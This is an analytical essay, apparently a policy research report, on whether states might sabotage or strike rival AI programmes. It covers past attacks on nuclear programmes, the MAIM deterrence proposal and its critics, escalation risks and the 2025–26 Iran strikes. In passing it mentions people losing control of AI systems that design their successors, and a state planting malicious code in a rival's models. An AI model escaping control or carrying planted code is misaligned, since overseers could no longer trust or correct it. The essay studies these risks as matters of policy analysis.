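In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and American officials believed the fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. William Perry, the secretary of defence, later wrote that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The reactor was an easy target, so the Americans worried less about whether a strike would succeed than about how North Korea would respond. North Korea had thousands of guns within range of Seoul and the surrounding area. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound about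 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in the first three months.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and that October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

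The agreement stopped North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years without a war. Critics regard it as a failure because North Korea eventually got the bomb, but the freeze lasted nearly twice as long as the delay Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how long an attack on Yongbyon would have delayed North Korea.

### Germany in July 1914

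None of these governments started a war with another great power. Scholars most often cite Germany in 1914 as the example of a great power that did so because it feared decline. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that major wars usually begin when the state with the strongest army expects a steep decline that it cannot prevent by other means. Germany feared Russia, which had more than twice its population and a fast-growing economy.

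Many historians share Fearon's view that German leaders hoped Russia would stand aside when they backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, but accepted the risk of a larger war. Copeland argued instead that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted the larger war and spent the last days of July making sure that Russia would appear to have started it. German workers might not have fought for an aggressor, so Germany waited for Russia to mobilise first.

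There is good evidence that German leaders feared Russia's rearmament. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign secretary that Germany should fight before Russia finished rearming. The evidence that Bethmann deliberately brought about the war is weaker. On the night of 29 July, after learning that Britain would probably fight, he urged Austria to accept mediation. Copeland thinks he wrote these telegrams for show, with later readers in mind, but it is at least as plausible that he had lost his nerve. Copeland's account also gives little weight to decisions made outside Germany. Austria wanted to crush Serbia for its own reasons, and Russia chose to mobilise with French support.

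The timing is also a problem for the theory. If German leaders wanted a preventive war, 1905 was a much better moment, because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and a revolution had paralysed its government. Copeland replies that German leaders did not yet think decline was unavoidable, and that their forces did not peak until 1914. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a historian can nearly always find a reason why the chosen year was the right one.

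Even Fearon's more cautious reading would be worrying in a crisis over AI, because a government could make war more likely just by caring less about avoiding it, even if it didn't want a preventive war.

### What the attacks and the near misses have in common

States have been much more willing to attack countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons than countries that did. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites in 1969, and some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but neither attack took place. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. There are too few cases to prove that nuclear weapons explain the difference, but all of them support that explanation. North Korea shows that conventional weapons can also deter an attack if they threaten something valuable enough.

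How exposed the facilities were mattered too. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each relied on one main site above ground. China had several sites deep in its interior, and the American plan to destroy them required a very large number of flights. But dispersal protects less than it seemed to in 2012, when Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran's many sites made an attack less likely.

States have attacked without good intelligence about a programme's purpose, and knowing the target's location apparently matters more to them. Israel knew where Osirak was but misjudged how quickly it could lead to a bomb. In 2007 the CIA was sure that the Syrian building was a reactor, but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because it could not find the other plants that Syria would have needed. Israel bombed it anyway.

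Governments considering an attack have also often looked for a partner. The United States approached the Soviet Union about China's nuclear programme, and the Soviet Union later approached the United States about China's and South Africa's. Israel asked the United States to bomb Syria's reactor. The government approached usually refused, and sometimes the plan was then dropped. Neither Washington nor Beijing could find a partner as powerful as itself for an attack on the other's AI programme, so either would have to attack more or less alone or not at all.

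### Why an AI programme is a different kind of target

A reactor stands in one place and takes years to build, often with foreign help. A leading AI programme depends on several companies, many data centres, imported chips, software and a few thousand skilled people. Engineers can copy a trained model to another building in hours. Iraq lost the Osirak reactor but kept its scientists, who then built a secret nuclear programme. Destroying a data centre would leave even more of an AI programme intact.

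Attackers also knew roughly what a nuclear programme had to achieve. A bomb requires enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and intelligence agencies could try to estimate when a state would have it. AI has no equivalent threshold that both sides would recognise. Attacks have worked best early in a programme, but a government would have trouble knowing whether a rival's AI programme was still at an early stage.

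A short delay could matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons, which makes an attack more tempting. Delaying China's first bomb by six months, from 1964 to 1965, would have meant very little. During an intelligence explosion, the attacker might use six months to build a lead that its rival could never close. A strike that would count as a failure by the standards used to judge the Osirak strike could then look worthwhile.

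## Could limited attacks stop a rival's AI programme?

In March 2025 three Americans proposed that states could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI programmes. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the programme before it succeeded. Every government would expect this, so none would have much reason to try.

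### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented MAIM partly as a description of the world as it is. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that states could not trust a rival that alone had superintelligence, so they would want to prevent this, and at present they probably could. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a government could not easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

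A government's possible responses range from espionage, through covert and open cyberattacks, to military strikes on data centres. It would start with the mildest and go further only if its rival carried on. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this sequence an escalation ladder and expect the early steps to serve as warnings.

*Superintelligence Strategy* seeks above all to deter "intelligence recursion", or AI research and development that runs without people. This could set off an intelligence explosion. People might also lose control of AI systems that were designing their own successors, which would endanger the responsible state's allies as well as its enemies.

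MAIM is also a set of recommendations. Without these measures, Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to sabotage each other anyway, with poor information and no agreed limits. They want governments to discuss which AI projects they would not tolerate, and to accept inspections that show what their data centres are doing. They also want governments to avoid protecting their AI programmes so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for power. The aim is to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

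Supporters of MAIM often call this sabotage "preemptive", but it would be preventive, since the rival is not about to attack.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers with second-strike capability deter each other through the threat of retaliation. Under MAIM, a rival would act before the AI programme succeeded, and the government running it would mainly risk losing the programme.

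Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think MAIM is weak compared with MAD. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, and will have enough surviving weapons to retaliate devastatingly. Both sides have understood this for decades. Sabotage of an AI programme, by contrast, might fail, the victim might never learn who was responsible, and few governments have thought about when they would attempt it.

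Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test. MAIM does not need a retaliatory force that can survive an attack, because the saboteur moves first. It does not need attribution either, because a government may be deterred by the risk of sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible.

They are right about retaliation, but their point about attribution conflicts with their expectation that early sabotage will warn a rival it has gone too far. A ruined training run is no warning if the rival's engineers blame a software bug. If the rival recognises the attack and knows who carried it out, it gets the warning, but it also knows whom to retaliate against.

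Threatening only the programme may also give a rival little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a government that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that an attack would hurt a determined rival enough to keep it from racing.

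To illustrate the difficulty with made-up numbers, suppose a government values winning the race at 10, and its rivals would stop it with probability q. If it would lose only the programme by failing, racing is worth 10 × (1 − q) and giving up is worth 0. The government should therefore race unless sabotage is certain to work.

The threat becomes more effective if sabotage also does other damage, or if the government gets something for holding back. Suppose the attack would also do 2 units of damage to the rest of the country. Racing is then worth 10 − 12q, and the government should give up if q is above about 83%. If its rivals also offer an agreement worth 3, such as a promise to slow their own programmes, the threshold falls to about 58%. So MAIM is much more likely to deter a government that can expect a decent settlement than one that expects only to fall behind.

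Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a government that refused to stop. The government would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods if rivals specifically tied their threats to those methods. This is a more modest aim than deterrence, since the race would continue, though more slowly.

### Red lines and visibility

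AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say which advance should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". If the United States moved towards superintelligence in small steps, China might never find one that was clearly worth risking a war over.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does have a red line, the start of an intelligence recursion, and agree that "AGI" would be too vague. But AI could take over research gradually. Suppose AI agents chose and ran 95% of a company's experiments, while a few people approved the plans each morning. The company could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous, but a foreign government might reasonably think the difference no longer mattered.

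Their other reply is that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test this. Such ambiguity will probably work less well for AI, because a company that trains a slightly better model may not realise that anyone considers this hostile, whereas a government that blacks out another country's cities knows that it is committing a hostile act.

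Abecassis raises a different problem with the same red line, arguing that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time needed at months to years, and that governments that allowed inspections could agree on an earlier red line with a wider margin. Nobody has yet seen a full recursion, so a government relying on those projections would be taking a considerable risk.

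Rivals would also have to know that someone had crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state might misjudge how dangerous an AI system was even if the developer worked in the open. MAIM's defenders rely at first on spies, who can exploit the companies' poor security, and later on inspections. Delaney, in his essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also thinks China could probably follow the technical work inside American projects. But forecasting a new technology's effects is much harder than tracking its development. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore have excellent information about American research and still be surprised by its effects.

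The plan's dependence on poor security is awkward because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, who could steal a model through the same weaknesses. American companies would have to keep those thieves out while remaining open to spies from a much more capable state. Delaney accepts this, and lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour.

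### Would the damage last?

An AI company can rebuild a data centre or move its work to another one, so Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks or strikes would stop a programme for long. Hendrycks and Khoja think the damage would be harder to repair, because the equipment is so expensive and the best of it comes from so few suppliers. A state that had to protect everything would also fall behind.

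This reply is more convincing for a single delay than for the several years that MAIM is meant to last. Suppose each successful attack delayed a programme by six months and the attacker needed three years to negotiate something better. The attacker would have to succeed six times. If each attack had an 80% chance of working, and one failure gave the rival enough time to finish, the chance of delaying the programme for three years would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Later attacks would probably be harder too, because the victim would be expecting them.

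A government could make attacks harder by spreading its computing across many sites or hiding some of it. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and methods for training one model across several sites. The companies also run many data centres for customers, and after an attack a government could order them to use some of these for research.

Defenders of MAIM reply that today's leading projects still need a great deal of computing power in one place, which would be slow and expensive to protect or disperse. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a rival fortified its data centres, refused to negotiate and ignored warnings, it would confirm that its intentions were hostile.

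The inference about hostile intentions is doubtful, because a government with no plans to dominate anyone would still want to protect its AI industry from sabotage, especially after a rival had threatened it. Frelinger and Mueller, for example, recommend a more resilient AI industry to make war less likely. If Beijing treated such measures as proof of an American bid for power, it might respond by attacking, even though they were meant to prevent an attack.

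Copied code is even harder to eliminate, because an attacker would have to find every copy of a trained model and could never be sure it had found them all.

But a copy of a model is of limited use without enough computing power to run it, and training its successor would take even more. An attacker might also make a developer distrust its own model. Delaney suggests in the IAPS essay that China could insert malicious code into American systems, or merely say that it had. The American armed forces might then hesitate to use those systems for anything important. This could deny the United States a military advantage without destroying any machines, provided engineers could not quickly show that the claim was false.

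Stealing a rival's model can also help the state that is behind. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, says such theft is arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Wildeford and Delaney think theft may prevent a large gap from ever opening. China would have little need to attack an American programme if it could steal the results.

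### The temptation to strike early or race in secret

A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its AI programme, and its rivals have a reason to attack the programme before it is hidden. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that a state might attack too soon because it had poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, fears that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would surprise governments.

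Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real, but attribute them to the race for superintelligence itself. They argue that without MAIM, a frightened government would still be tempted to attack, and would have fewer ways to find out whether it needed to. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

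This is a good argument that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the danger, but it doesn't show that adopting MAIM would reduce it. The talks and inspections would probably help, but states could have those without threatening sabotage. The threat itself could make things worse, because governments would develop the tools to carry it out and their rivals would prepare for an attack. A government whose hackers had broken into a data centre's network might also feel pressure to act before the owners could find them and shut them out.

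The defenders think governments will accept inspections only if they have something to fear from refusing. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would voluntarily agree to halt AI development without a way to detect and stop violations. Abecassis would rather begin with the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which he wrote with Scher and other colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while still letting people use today's safer AI.

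The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call a threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the phrase better fits a state trying to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would dare to attack the other.

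### How likely is any of this?

Delaney later tried to assess whether MAIM describes how governments would really behave. In the IAPS essay, he assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China might attack. He splits the argument into three claims and gives each a probability.

He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. He defines that disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. An intelligence explosion could give China good reason for this fear, and it would probably be slow enough for Chinese spies to notice. But Chinese leaders might trust their nuclear deterrent or find the prospect too speculative to act on.

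Delaney estimates that if China did expect disempowerment, there is about a 60% chance it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. He thinks China would take large risks to protect its sovereignty. But it might expect to catch up by copying American models, and it would fear retaliation. A strike on the American mainland would be especially dangerous because China apparently has no long-range missile that Washington could be sure was not carrying a nuclear warhead. Launching missiles at another country's civilian companies would also depart drastically from how states behave now, although cyberattacks are already common.

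If China did delay the programme, Delaney again estimates a chance of about 60% that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Most Americans do not care much about dominating the world through AI but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. Backing down would also be easier if China agreed to slow its own programme. But American leaders might not want to look weak, or might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

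The probability that all three claims are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Multiplying the estimates is valid because each one assumes that the previous claims are true.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay the American programme by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays the programme, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
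| China delays the programme, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The 17% is perhaps the most worrying number here. On Delaney's estimates, if China seriously damaged the American programme, there would be a 40% chance that the United States refused to give way. Refusal would not necessarily mean war, since the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres without retaliating. But 40% is a high chance of failure for a policy meant to prevent a confrontation.

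The result is sensitive to small changes in the three probabilities. It would be 51% if each were 80%, and 12.5% if each were 50%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against.

Delaney's definition also leaves out MAIM's best outcome, in which China's threats convince the United States to slow down before anyone attacks. His calculation would count this as a failure by China to delay the programme through an attack, although deterrence had worked. Delaney recognises that Washington might choose not to race if it expected to give in later, but his 60% doesn't cover that possibility. His figures may therefore understate the chance that a threat of sabotage would slow AI development.

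Delaney doesn't think the 25% is enough to decide whether governments should want MAIM. That depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, and on how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without the extra time MAIM might provide. It also depends on how much better or worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one it shared with China.

People who disagree on these questions will want opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM might build data centres in remote places, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. Someone who preferred an American victory in the race would fortify them and commit the United States to severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should support research into verification, since even a government that expects to race may later want an agreement it can check.

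### The Stokes report and its reception

Delaney asked what China might do if the United States was ahead. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, considered what the United States might do if China was about to win.

His report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, came out on 27 August 2026. It mostly covers how AGI might affect the rivalry between the United States and China, and Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. One of the summary's nine recommendations is that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. The summary also calls for diplomatic channels with China and does not mention military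 strikes.

In the body of the report, Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He thought that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considered military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including before the system was finished. But he called this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*.

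Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September than in the report, which recommended an exercise and discussed possible attacks. He said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked backwards from the science to the policy. He did not call for an attack on China in the report or at the event.

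Some press coverage blurred these distinctions. At least one article combined a written sentence about bombing with Stokes's spoken remark about planning, as if they were a single statement. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented a contingency as an instruction.

Planning such attacks is also risky. American agencies would have to find out which Chinese data centres mattered most and how to disable them. If Chinese counter-intelligence noticed, it would have trouble telling a precaution from preparations for an attack. Stokes worries that China could overtake the United States through a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in an area such as robotics. In that case, the agencies would know unusually little, and might have been watching the wrong laboratories.

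On 4 September, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) responded with *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) (roughly, "Utterly reckless: US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres"). The article acknowledged that a think-tank report is not American policy, but complained that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere, and said that competition over technology is no reason for war. It also quoted an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who warned that bombing Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it reckless to attack them over what someone might or might not do with them in future.

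The next day a Shanghai outlet published *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (看看新闻全球眼, 2026), in which Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute responded to the report. According to the headline, talk of attacking Chinese data centres showed that the United States was getting desperate. These articles are commentary and do not show what the Chinese government thought.

Stokes also favours talking to Beijing. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises an essay in which he and Daniel Remler urged President Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping and seek measures to prevent accidents. This fits the more cooperative side of MAIM, in which rivals explain their fears to each other before acting on them. The reaction to Stokes's report suggests that such talks could be difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja predicted in 2025 that people would come to accept sabotage of a dangerous AI project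 as self-preservation. A year later, Guancha and Hartung still described an attack on data centres as reckless.

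## How does a limited attack grow into a full war?

A government that attacked a rival's data centres would be gambling that the rival would rather accept the loss than fight a war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that full nuclear retaliation could be as bad for the attacker as letting its rival build superintelligence. But the attacker might expect the rival to hold back, especially after a cyberattack or a conventional strike, because the rival would want to avoid nuclear war too. A government may therefore be more likely to launch an attack that seems unlikely to cause a nuclear war.

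### Ladders and thresholds

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn compared conflict between nuclear powers to a ladder with 44 rungs. The lowest rung was a crisis fought mostly with words, and the highest was a "spasm" war in which each side fired everything it had. Kahn divided the rungs into groups with six thresholds between them. He thought leaders would hesitate most at a threshold, because crossing it would visibly change the kind of conflict they were in.

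One of these thresholds was an attack on a superpower's own territory, which Kahn called the central sanctuary. He placed it above the first use of nuclear weapons because he thought the two sides might use a few on a distant battlefield before either attacked the other's homeland. A missile strike on one data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would therefore be high on his ladder, even if it killed nobody.

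This threshold may be weaker than Kahn supposed. Ukraine has attacked targets deep inside Russia for years, including nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response. But Ukraine cannot destroy Russia, and Moscow might react very differently to American missiles.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that limits work best when both sides can recognise them without discussing them. In the Korean War, American aircraft mostly left bases in China alone, and Chinese forces did not bomb American bases in Japan. Attacks on AI have few such obvious limits. An attacker could set a model back a month by corrupting its training data, cutting the power or blowing up the building. No government has shown which of these it would treat as an act of war.

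### How the fighting spreads

In the first hours after an attack, the victim's leaders may know what has happened but not whether more attacks will follow. Suppose an attack has shut down several data centres. If it is the start of a bigger campaign, waiting will do the victim 100 units more harm than hitting back hard at once. If the attack is already over, hitting back hard will do 20 units more harm than waiting, because it will start needless fighting. The leaders should then hit back hard if they see more than a one in six chance of a bigger campaign, so they could be right to escalate even if they think the attack was probably limited.

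The attacker can promise not to strike again, but it would make the same promise if it were planning a second strike. Cyberattacks add to the target's doubt. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. If its engineers found malicious code in one data centre, they would have to wonder whether the air defences were infected too.

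Even leaders who were sure that the attack was over might retaliate to deter another. They would probably try to match the damage, but the two sides may measure damage differently. If China wrecked an American data centre worth $10 billion without killing anyone, the United States might destroy several cheaper Chinese ones to match the financial loss. If those strikes killed forty workers, the United States might still consider the response equal, while China might see it as an escalation because its own attack had killed no one.

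An attack can also threaten nuclear forces by accident. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, described the danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Armed forces use some of the same satellites, radars and communications for nuclear and conventional war. American early-warning satellites watch for a nuclear attack but also help to intercept conventional missiles. China might disable them in a conventional war so that its missiles could reach American bases. Officials in Washington would then lose their warning of a nuclear attack and might conclude that China was about to launch one.

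Acton thinks entanglement could cause escalation even if Washington understood China's motive. American commanders might worry that they would soon be unable to find China's nuclear missiles, and want to destroy them while they still could. In 2018 the US government warned that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning and command systems.

AI could create more of these connections. An attack meant to stop a company from training a model might also cut off software that generals use to track enemy forces, if both run in the same building. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) argues that once a site contributes meaningfully to military activity, keeping commercial work there becomes a liability.

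If the damage is only temporary, the attacker has to strike again. Delaying a rival for three years, six months at a time, would take six attacks. If each had a 10% chance of starting a wider war, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If the victim had put air defences around its data centres, the attacker would have to destroy those too, and the sabotage would then look like an air war.

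A limited attack can draw in allies because the AI industry spans many countries. Taiwan's chip factories depend on machines from a Dutch company, and American companies run data centres on several continents. An attack on an American AI company may therefore hit another country's territory. In a war near China, the United States would also depend on bases in Japan, which would make Japan a target.

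### Why escalation often stops

Most limited attacks do not end in a full war. The evidence is clearest for cyberattacks. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019) examined more than 250 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that victims usually responded mildly or not at all. Armed retaliation was extremely rare. After the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage Iranian centrifuges, Iran did not start a war, though American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

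*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) gives practical reasons why cyberattacks are unlikely to escalate into war. A powerful cyberattack takes a long time to prepare and may not work, so a victim often has no strong cyber response ready. The damage is also usually too small to justify a military strike. Public opinion may also limit escalation. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack, even when they considered the two about equally serious.

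This record is only partly reassuring about AI. Researchers can count only the operations that became public, and most of those were espionage or minor disruption. None was meant to stop a nuclear power from gaining what its rival feared would be permanent dominance.

Armed clashes can also stop short of full war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. Each government told its people that it had won. A month later, a larger attack on Iran also seemed to have ended quickly.

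### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Its main stated aim was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, but it also attacked missile sites and killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. The day before, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran had also declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the 13th.

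On 22 June the United States joined Israel's war against Iran by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. It aimed to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium, including at Fordow, which lies under a mountain, beyond the reach of Israel's bombs. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving advance warning. Nobody died there, President Trump thanked Iran for the notice, and the fighting ended on 24 June.

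Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, and repeated the claim in the February 2026 speech printed by Small Wars Journal. The main enrichment plants were destroyed or badly damaged, but nobody outside Iran could establish what had happened to the uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. Weapons usually need about 90%, which takes fairly little further enrichment. The stock contained roughly 265 kg of the uranium isotope used in bombs, enough for about ten by the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kg per bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the stock had probably survived.

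In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It agreed in September on procedures for new inspections, but cancelled the deal in November, when the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, all except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but Iran had not let them into any of the bombed ones.

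Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA could not tell whether the activity was repairs, salvage or an attempt to restart the programme.

On 2 February Iran told the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable, and that cooperation would be possible if the threats ended. The agency replied that Iran could not attach such a condition. The threat of another attack was supposed to keep Iran from rebuilding, but it was also Iran's stated reason for keeping inspectors out.

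American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks on 17 February and met again on the 26th. Technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

### Did the first strikes cause the war?

The second attack was far larger than the first. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Ward (2026) reported that Trump also aimed to destroy Iran's missiles and navy. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, joined the war, and Israel began occupying southern Lebanon. Some of the Gulf states struck back at Iran.

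In June, *A tentative deal is reached to end the Iran war* (Ahmed, Frankel and colleagues) reported an agreement to stop the fighting and reopen the strait. But by 11 July Trump had declared the truce over, although talks continued, according to *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026). The war was still going on in early December.

The strikes of June 2025 help explain the war. They damaged Iran's nuclear programme without eliminating it, so the attackers had to decide whether to strike again. They also led Iran to shut out the inspectors who could have shown whether it was rebuilding. Trump had publicly warned Iran not to resume its nuclear work, and when he announced the war, he accused it of doing so. He may have felt he had to carry out his threat. Iran's mild response in 2025 may also have persuaded Washington that another attack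 would draw little retaliation, though this is a guess about American leaders' thinking.

American officials gave other reasons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Israel was going to attack anyway, and Iran would then have retaliated against American bases. Trump said he might instead have pushed Israel to attack, because he thought Iran would strike first. CTV News quoted him promising to eliminate "imminent threats from the Iranian regime". But Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence that Iran was about to attack the United States. If Warner was right, the war was preventive, although officials presented it as preemptive.

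Another explanation is that Iran looked unusually weak. Its currency had collapsed in December, its ally Hezbollah had lost much of its strength, and the government had killed thousands of people while suppressing protests in January. Trump encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lobbied him for a joint attack on the leadership. This explains the timing and the choice of targets better than the nuclear programme does. Critics have also accused both leaders of seeking a distraction from trouble at home, but this accusation is hard to test.

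If the uranium had been the main reason for the war, it should have been the attackers' first concern. In April Trump said he did not care about it because it was underground. After three months of war, Reuters (2026) reported that the IAEA's assessment of the nuclear programme had changed little since February. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, believed the enriched uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026).

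In November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A few days later, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" over access to the bombed sites, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

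The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites were probably one cause of the 2026 war. They did not end Iran's nuclear program and made what remained harder to measure, which strengthened the case for attacking again. But they do not explain the decision to kill Iran's leaders and encourage an uprising. Israel and Iran had also attacked each other directly in 2024, so they might have gone to war in 2026 even if Israel had not bombed the sites the year before.

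An attack on a Chinese or American AI programme could leave the same uncertainty about what had survived. But unlike Iran, both countries have nuclear weapons, so an attacker would have a much stronger reason to stop after the first attack.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war also included what Balents calls the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banks and payment services, according to the Modern War Institute. Another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month later, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets.

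Data centres are hard to hide or protect, and one hit can harm many organisations because a single site may hold the data of banks, shops and government offices. Their military use is another reason to attack them. Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, reports that AI-powered software from the American company Palantir helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the war's opening days. The retired American general David Deptula took Iran's attacks on Amazon as proof that data centres are an extension of national power.

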